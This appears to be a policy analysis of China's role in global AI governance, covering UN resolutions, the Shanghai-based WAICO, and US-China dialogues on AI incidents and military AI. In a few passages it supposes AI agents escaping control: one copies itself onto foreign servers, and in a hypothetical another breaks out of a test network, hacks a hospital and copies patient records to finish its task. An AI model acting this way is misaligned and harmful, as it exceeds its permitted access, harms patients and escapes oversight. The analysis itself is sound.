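On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they lack. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. In March of that year, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

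The two governments could support each other's texts because the wording offended nobody. For example, China's resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could read that as a criticism of American chip controls, but the text didn't mention the controls, so American diplomats could support it.

The 2025 Action Plan is longer and more practical. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI an "international public good" in the introduction and then makes 13 points. Most of the first seven are about spreading AI through better infrastructure, open-source communities, shared data and cleaner energy. Standards, public services and safety get one point each. The last three cover the UN, help for developing countries, and the role of companies and researchers.

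In point 11 the ministry wants governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel" while respecting national sovereignty and differences in development. It also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. In point 12 it asks the leading AI countries to build joint laboratories and datasets with poorer countries and train people there.

The plan leaves governments a lot of discretion. In point 5, the ministry wants "non-sensitive" technology to flow freely, but each government would decide what is sensitive. Washington could say it already meets this request and withholds only sensitive chips. Beijing could say the same about the 40 technologies it proposed to control in October 2026.

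### Xi's four proposals

Xi's four proposals in Shanghai in July 2026 covered innovation, safety, culture and global governance. He also objected to overstretching the concept of "national security", a complaint Chinese officials usually make about American limits on technology exports.

The complaint has some merit, since a government can call almost any trade barrier a security measure. But it is awkward for China to make, given its own broad use of *anquan* and its draft export controls. Xi's principle needs a test for when a security claim goes too far, and that test would have to apply to China's claims too.

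Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, set out the case for the proposals more fully in *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao accepted that every country has legitimate security concerns but warned that too many barriers would reduce innovation and raise costs. As barriers, Xiao listed export controls on chips, limits on access to computing power and laws that keep data inside a country, though China has such data laws itself.

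Xiao also argued that for many poorer countries, using AI in health care, farming or schools is more urgent than debating frontier models. That is probably true for most health ministries. But a poorer country that uses AI in its hospitals also needs the models to be safe, and it is less likely than China or the United States to find a hidden fault.

### What China signed at the AI summits

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits outside the UN. China's record there is mixed.

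| Summit | Closing text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement | Signed neither | Signed both |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed |

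The most important gap is at Seoul, where China took no part in the leaders' session and attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement. The ministers who signed agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight. These ideas were already familiar to Chinese experts, since Chinese scientists had agreed to red lines on similar subjects in Beijing two months earlier.

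China may have stayed out because the Seoul meetings grew out of cooperation among American allies, or because officials did not want to commit to thresholds that others would draft. Either would fit China's refusal to endorse the blueprint on military AI in Seoul that September. The Paris and New Delhi texts were easier to accept because they dealt more with access and development and set no limits on what a laboratory could build.

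### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the two UN bodies that China supports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two of any nationality, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence every year but do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

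China has backed both and voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials said the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

China gives up little by supporting these bodies, because neither can inspect a laboratory or give a government an order. The United States would have given up just as little, which makes its refusal harder to defend. China also finds some of the panel's work useful. Xiao cited its warning that the "AI divide" is increasingly about who has the capacity to shape the technology's future, as well as who has access to it.

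### What WAICO is

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

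WAICO's official aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, listed more specific functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO would harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft agreement, which Mail.ru carried, limited the work to civilian purposes, so autonomous weapons would fall outside it.

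Article 5(1) of the WAICO agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). The Council makes decisions and may admit observers, and the Secretariat carries out the decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO has no court to settle disputes and no separate body of inspectors. The Council might create committees later, but a member that joined in 2026 did not agree to let anyone inspect its data centres.

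It is less clear how far the Council can bind its members. Magliveras imagines WAICO adopting legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That would be a significant power, but so far it is only a possibility. An organisation can also harmonise standards by publishing voluntary recommendations.

Signing was the first step towards membership. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. The one-sentence decision made China the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, which described WAICO on 10 November as still preparing to become fully operational.

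Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. Vesti reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry has to notify the Chinese government because China is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the decree, so 26 November is probably the date of the decree, not the date the agreement takes effect.

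### Who joined and who stayed out

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the signatories to the treaty establishing the organization. The site is better known for cars, but its list matches the regional totals in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, which reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed at the end of July.

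| Signatories | Countries |
|---|---|
| Africa, 16 July | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia, 16 July | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe and Latin America, 16 July | Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela |
| 30 and 31 July | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

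By November there were 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. The headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates how widely countries had signed on.

None of the countries in the table belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies or to the European Union. India also stayed out, five months after hosting the New Delhi summit. It often speaks for developing countries and would have been the most valuable recruit. WAICO does include some democracies, since Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa joined at the start.

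Of the two leading AI powers, only China is a signatory, and most of the other signatories are more likely to buy advanced AI than to build it. The other signatories could outvote China on the Council if each member has one vote, but governments that hope for computing power or training from China, the host country, may hesitate to vote against it.

SESEC describes WAICO as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 and works under the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The comparison supports one Chinese complaint, that rich countries had already set up their own AI body and poorer countries had little influence over it.

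### What developing countries get

China offers developing countries training, technology and a place in joint projects. In September 2024 Wang Yi promised them ten training programmes by the end of 2025. *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026) reports that Fudan University announced a visiting-scholar programme for the Global South at the July 2026 conference. An official from a ministry with no AI specialists may benefit more from one of these programmes than from a seat on the WAICO Council.

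The NDRC and other departments also released an international cooperation plan on 17 July. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open source and digital skills. The NDRC published with the plan ten case studies of Chinese AI projects that involve foreign partners.

Most of the countries in Zeng Yi's 2026 assessment lacked stable resources for carrying out AI policy, so they do need help. China also benefits, because engineers who learn on Chinese models and cloud services will tend to buy them later. American and European aid programmes have often worked the same way. A country can accept the training without buying the products.

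It is harder to tell how much help is on offer. A plan to improve access to computing power could mean a national data centre or a few hours on a Chinese server. China is short of advanced chips itself, so it may find teaching people easier than lending them hardware.

### A proposal for a stronger UN framework

Chinese officials rarely explain what the UN should do once it is the main channel. The fullest answer comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a proposal led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The proposal starts from the problem that UN work on AI is scattered. UNESCO handles ethics, the ITU handles technical standards and the Human Rights Council handles privacy, with too little coordination among them.

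They propose a global platform with a mandate from the General Assembly to set standards, coordinate the agencies and exercise some oversight of governments. Countries would gradually take on binding duties through international conventions. The group also wants regular public reviews of whether states keep their promises, a warning network using companies' risk assessments, and binding arbitration for cross-border disputes.

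Experts would handle routine matters, specialised organisations would deal with risks in their own fields, and senior government leaders would deal with dangers that might affect whole societies. For example, a chatbot that gives poor medical advice could stay with the experts, while a model that had copied itself onto servers in several countries would need ministers' attention quickly.

The group borrowed from several existing bodies:

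| Model | Field | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Climate | Assesses the science for governments |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Aviation | Sets standards for safe flight |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Nuclear power | Has countries review one another's safety reports |
| International Health Regulations | Disease | Organise warnings and emergency responses |

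The proposal goes well beyond official policy, and no government has adopted it. The contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and CAICT, as well as people from Moscow, Munich and Southampton. But it shows that a Chinese scientist with good access to officials, working through a body close to the main regulator, can argue for binding international obligations. WAICO, which China founded, has fewer powers than the proposal calls for.

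### Does being affected give every country an equal say?

Zeng and colleagues cite the rise in reported AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence that AI affects everyone. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase must reflect growing press interest. The claim is convincing even without these figures, because fraudsters can clone voices in any country and anyone can download an open model.

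Countries don't necessarily need an equal say in every decision about AI. Companies in the United States and China develop the overwhelming majority of the most advanced models. If those two countries rejected a limit on dangerous training runs, it would achieve very little, even if the other 191 UN member states accepted it. An agreement between the two alone could prevent a great deal of harm, which is one reason China also pursues bilateral talks with the United States.

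Guterres gave the best reply at the Shanghai conference when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Two powers that negotiate alone will look after their own interests. They might agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists, which would help everyone, and also to keep advanced chips from other countries, which would have no chance to object.

Giving governments equal votes is also a crude way to represent people. India has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Dominica fewer than 100,000, but each gets one vote in the General Assembly. A government's vote also may not protect its citizens from that government. People who fear surveillance by their own police gain nothing when those police help write the international rules.

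The Chinese argument is convincing on questions such as labels, shared standards and help for countries with few resources, because rules on these work better when more countries adopt them. It is weaker on limits for frontier models, because the two leading countries have to agree on those first. Other countries could still help write the terms and would have good reason to demand any test results.

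### Is the UN too slow?

If TC260, a single Chinese committee, struggles to keep up with AI, the UN's 193 member governments are unlikely to do better. Governments agreed in September 2024, in the UN's Pact for the Future, to start work on the scientific panel and the dialogue. The resolution creating them took another eleven months, and the first dialogue was due almost a year after that. TC260 released the first version of its Safety Framework in the same month as the Pact, and the third two months after the date set for the first dialogue.

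WAICO moved faster than the United Nations, with less than a year between Li Qiang's proposal and the signing. This was easier because the governments most likely to disagree with China never joined, whereas the UN has 193 members and cannot leave out those that object. Most of the governments that signed still have to approve the agreement.

Under the World Internet Conference proposal, specialised UN agencies would do the detailed technical work and the General Assembly would supply the authority. Governments that dislike each other already follow common rules for landing aircraft, which is encouraging, but those rules took decades to develop. Each government also wants its own planes to land safely, whereas a laboratory might gain an advantage by ignoring a limit on AI.

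American opposition is a bigger obstacle to UN governance of AI than slow procedure. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The UN cannot be the main channel for governing frontier models while the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories, rejects that role.

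This probably suits Beijing to some extent, because it can call for UN leadership while expecting Washington to block it. But the case for the UN is also made outside China. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by Camelli and de Mooij of New York University, begins with a chapter on why the UN must lead.

### Sovereignty and inspection

The conflict between sovereignty and enforcement is the most serious difficulty for the Chinese position. If every country agreed not to train a model that could design biological weapons, someone would have to check each laboratory's compliance by examining its computing records, testing its unreleased models or visiting its data centre. If a government treated all of these as internal affairs, other countries would have to rely on its word.

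Zeng and colleagues list the lack of effective verification first among the gaps in international practice, but some of their models would not close this gap. One is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which countries report on their own power stations and answer questions from other countries. The convention does not provide for inspections, so although the process can embarrass a government that has been careless, it is unlikely to reveal that a government has lied.

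The health regulations are a less reassuring precedent. In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Chinese officials said politics had shaped the plan, and the organisation had no power to make China accept it. Foreign governments would remember that refusal if an AI model escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

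China's best reply is that sovereign states can consent to inspection, as China did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. International inspectors visit chemical plants in China under that treaty. On this view, inspections violate sovereignty when powerful countries impose them on weak ones, but not when all countries accept them on equal terms.

That answer works in principle, but it would be much stronger if China named an AI inspection it would accept. The Governance Initiative and the 2025 plan contain no such offer. The United States might well refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but that would be easier to establish if China made the offer first.

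### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

In 2023 China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework, but three years later it founded WAICO outside that framework. Chinese officials do not regard this as a change of course. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as a way to practise multilateralism and answer the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. A month before the signing, the government said all parties were welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Klerk reported that WAICO will treat the UN as the central platform.

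Xinhua reported that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The remark was friendly but careful, since it connected WAICO to a Chinese proposal and not to the UN's own panel or dialogue. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO cannot yet provide that, as it has only 38 signatories.

At the same event, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan went further, saying that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. If he is right, WAICO would compete with the UN, whatever its founding agreement says about the UN Charter.

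Magliveras explains how WAICO might influence the UN without openly competing with it. If WAICO produced binding rules on AI first, the UN could hardly ignore them in the Global Dialogue. If governments then asked the scientific panel to draft a legal text, WAICO's rules would be an obvious starting point. China would then have helped write the UN's first draft through an organisation of which the United States was not a member.

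This weakens the claim that China wants the rules to come from a body where every country has an equal say, because countries outside WAICO would see the draft only after 38 others had agreed on it. It isn't improper, though. The OECD's AI principles, which rich countries wrote, influenced later international texts in much the same way, and the United States and India could also join WAICO and argue their positions as members.

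WAICO is still too new to displace existing bodies, and its plans for standards indicate its role better than its references to the Charter do. If the Council sends proposals to the ITU and ISO, whose role China supported in its 2025 plan, it will help poorer countries take part in bodies where they often have few experts. If it publishes its own standards and asks members to buy only products that meet them, companies will have to choose between two sets of rules.

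## Talks between China and the United States

Most of the leading AI laboratories are American, and the United States rejects UN control over AI and has not joined WAICO. China therefore has to talk to Washington directly if it wants to influence how those laboratories behave. Chinese officials have used these talks to ask for cooperation on AI risks, to object to American chip controls and to seek treatment as an equal power.

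### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained that China misused AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

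Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to match it, so the public commitment was mainly new for China.

The promise required little of either government, since few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also covers only the final decision. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, a president who ordered a nuclear strike in response would have kept the promise. Neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. But the promise is clear about which decision people must make, unlike some later agreements.

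### The Beijing and Washington summits, 2026

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the meeting led to a Board of Trade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September summits together produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks. The known details of those agreements date from September.

A few days before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Bessent had said beforehand that he wanted to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). He expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models. Including open-weight models was important because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

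China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

Moving AI into the trade talks has advantages because He Lifeng and Scott Bessent outrank the officials who met in Geneva, and they already negotiate with each other regularly. But neither man's staff specialises in testing AI models. Negotiators may also be tempted to withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on tariffs or rare earths.

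Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese account of what the leaders agreed on AI. The main reports of the White House's version are Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

| | Chinese account | American account |
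|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Scope | Exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits | Discuss the technology's risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The two governments' accounts differ most on what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term but kept "AI" in its own name for the dialogue.

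Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue does not limit it to such systems. Officials will still need to agree on what the term means before they write any rules, because a Chinese translator who took "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense might conclude that the dialogue did not cover an incident involving an ordinary coding agent.

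### How China reconciles the dialogue with the UN

At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was closer to the American model of AI governance and marked a change in China's position. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the bilateral dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good around the world and part of a stable relationship with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

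Guo's answer works well for an incident channel, because two countries can warn each other about a runaway agent without changing international rules or reducing the UN's role.

China criticizes rules that a few countries write among themselves, so its talks with the United States would fit that position less well if the two governments began writing definitions between themselves. If they agreed on what counts as a major AI risk and then brought their definition to the UN, the other 191 members could object, but they would find it hard to change a text that both AI powers had already accepted.

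Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested placing the talks in a broader framework in which more countries could be heard, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account did not explain how other countries would take part.

### The November dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

Yuyuan Tantian also published the most detailed Chinese agenda for the November round. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. One was how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents each country must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to do so.

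Bessent's aims overlapped with these. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also mentioned a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

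The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, and that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin still described the meeting as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th and, if so, who attended and what they discussed.

Xi and Trump held a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

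This would cover many more decisions than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. None of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation, but China has not confirmed Bessent's account of the private meeting, whereas both governments published the 2024 promise.

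The wording is also vague. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an officer could authorise an attack in the morning and let drones choose hundreds of targets by themselves that afternoon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

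### Liu Chong's response levels

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has proposed that China and the United States manage AI risks together by agreeing on shared terms for the risks, then setting levels of response that change with the risk. These levels would replace fixed red lines. CICIR advises on foreign policy but cannot commit the government, so this is an expert's proposal, not China's negotiating position.

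In a hypothetical example, a Chinese laboratory is testing an agent on a practice network. Without anyone ordering it to, the agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into an American hospital group's computers and copies patients' records to help it finish its task. The hospital's engineers trace the intrusion to an address in China, and it looks just like espionage.

Shared terms would help the two governments discuss an incident involving an AI agent. Without them, a Chinese official might see a laboratory accident where an American official sees a hostile act. The governments would need one term for an attack that a person orders and another for an attack that an agent starts by itself. They would also need to agree that the second kind is worth reporting even if it does little damage.

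The response could then depend on what the agent was doing:

| Situation | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The laboratory has stopped the agent, and it took nothing important | The governments exchange a technical report later |
| The agent is still inside the hospital's network | China sends an alert within hours, with the addresses and methods the agent is using, and the laboratory cancels its credentials |
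| The agent has disrupted treatment or copied itself to other countries | Senior leaders talk, both countries help contain the agent, and they warn the other governments affected |

These levels are only an illustration, but they show the appeal of flexibility. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a red line that no AI agent should be able to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Officials could spend days arguing about whether the theft of medical records crosses that line. With graded levels, they could start with a modest response and strengthen it as they learned more.

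Flexibility also makes it easier to evade responsibility. China and the United States would each be grading accidents at their own laboratories and would have good reasons to choose the lowest level. A government could also pass off ordinary hacking as the work of a runaway agent. The other side would probably want to see the agent's logs before believing that claim, but the logs might contain commercial or military secrets.

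Another advantage of fixed red lines is that developers can use them before anything goes wrong. A laboratory that finds its agent can break into hospital computer systems could refuse to release it, whereas a scheme for responding to incidents mostly helps afterwards. The governments could combine the two ideas, for example by making it a fixed rule to report any agent that enters another country's systems without permission and leaving only the response open to judgement.

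### Chips, copying and verification

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Companies that could not buy the chips had been renting computing power from data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules broke the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

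The talks were especially awkward for Bessent, who leads a dialogue with China about shared AI risks while helping to limit China's access to the technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the chip rule. An American official might see no contradiction, because slowing a rival's most dangerous models could also reduce risk, but a Chinese official would find it hard to tell that motive from a wish to win.

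The dispute has not ended the talks so far. The summit went ahead, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors and military equipment, so China could have retaliated by letting the ban resume. The suspension runs only until 27 January, though, so Beijing can still threaten to restore the ban.

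American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this, and Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, but the American companies object to competitors distilling theirs without permission.

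This makes cooperation on testing harder, because testing a model thoroughly and copying it both require asking it many difficult questions. An American laboratory would hesitate to give Chinese testers that access, and a Chinese laboratory would probably worry about American intelligence services. The governments could start by exchanging test methods without exchanging models, as Bessent seemed to suggest, though they might still withhold their best tests.

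The military understanding would be even harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval. An army could also change this with a software update after the inspectors left.

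An incident channel needs less trust. If China warned that an AI agent was attacking American hospitals through a particular flaw, the hospitals could check for the flaw themselves. But they could not tell whether a month without warnings meant that there had been no incidents or that nobody had reported them.

### The American sceptics

Bessent's own remarks support part of the sceptics' case. After the summit, he said that American laboratories' "substantial lead" was the country's best protection against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On this view, attackers will use Chinese models whatever Beijing signs, and the United States needs better models to stop them, so an agreement that slowed American companies would leave the country less safe.

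This argument is reasonable when applied to hackers but much less reassuring about loss of control, because a lead over China does not make an American model obey its operators. A lead could even increase the risk if the leading laboratory met a new kind of failure before anyone had learned to handle it.

Other sceptics doubt that China would keep its word. Rubio said that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest, which is surely true, but he also said that both governments would pursue their national interests. A warning system needs only an interest that they share, such as keeping unknown agents out of their power grids.

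China's past behaviour gives the sceptics better evidence. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest against American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials have treated communication as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most. The two governments could reduce this danger by having technical staff run the channel and agreeing to keep it open during political disputes, but neither has announced such an arrangement.

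Chinese negotiators also have reason to wonder which US position Bessent was representing. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Yet Mint, citing Fox News, reported that he had also said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

### The Chinese response to calls for slower development

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had annoyed Beijing with their warnings in September. On 30 November they published new essays calling for more caution. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, several of China's most senior AI experts rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

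Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most and that China should not hold back its industry unnecessarily. He wanted regulators to focus on whether systems are reliable, but he thought they should restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

Gao's exception is close to what the Americans fear. He also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, so the exception was probably not an afterthought. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the forum, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. He still preferred paying continued attention to how models behave over slowing development. But if he is right about self-improvement, regulators may soon face systems that fall under Gao's exception, and restricting the most advanced systems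 would in effect slow development.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with a stake in the AI industry set the pace of development, which he wanted to be based on scientific evidence and market conditions. His suspicion is understandable because a pause would benefit the leading companies, while Chinese developers would give up their chance to catch up and still face the chip controls.

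Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting that need not obstruct innovation. But aviation regulators do obstruct innovation when they have to. They keep a new airliner out of service until it passes its tests, and in March 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Chinese regulators did not wait for the market to decide, or for the United States, which grounded the aircraft two days later.
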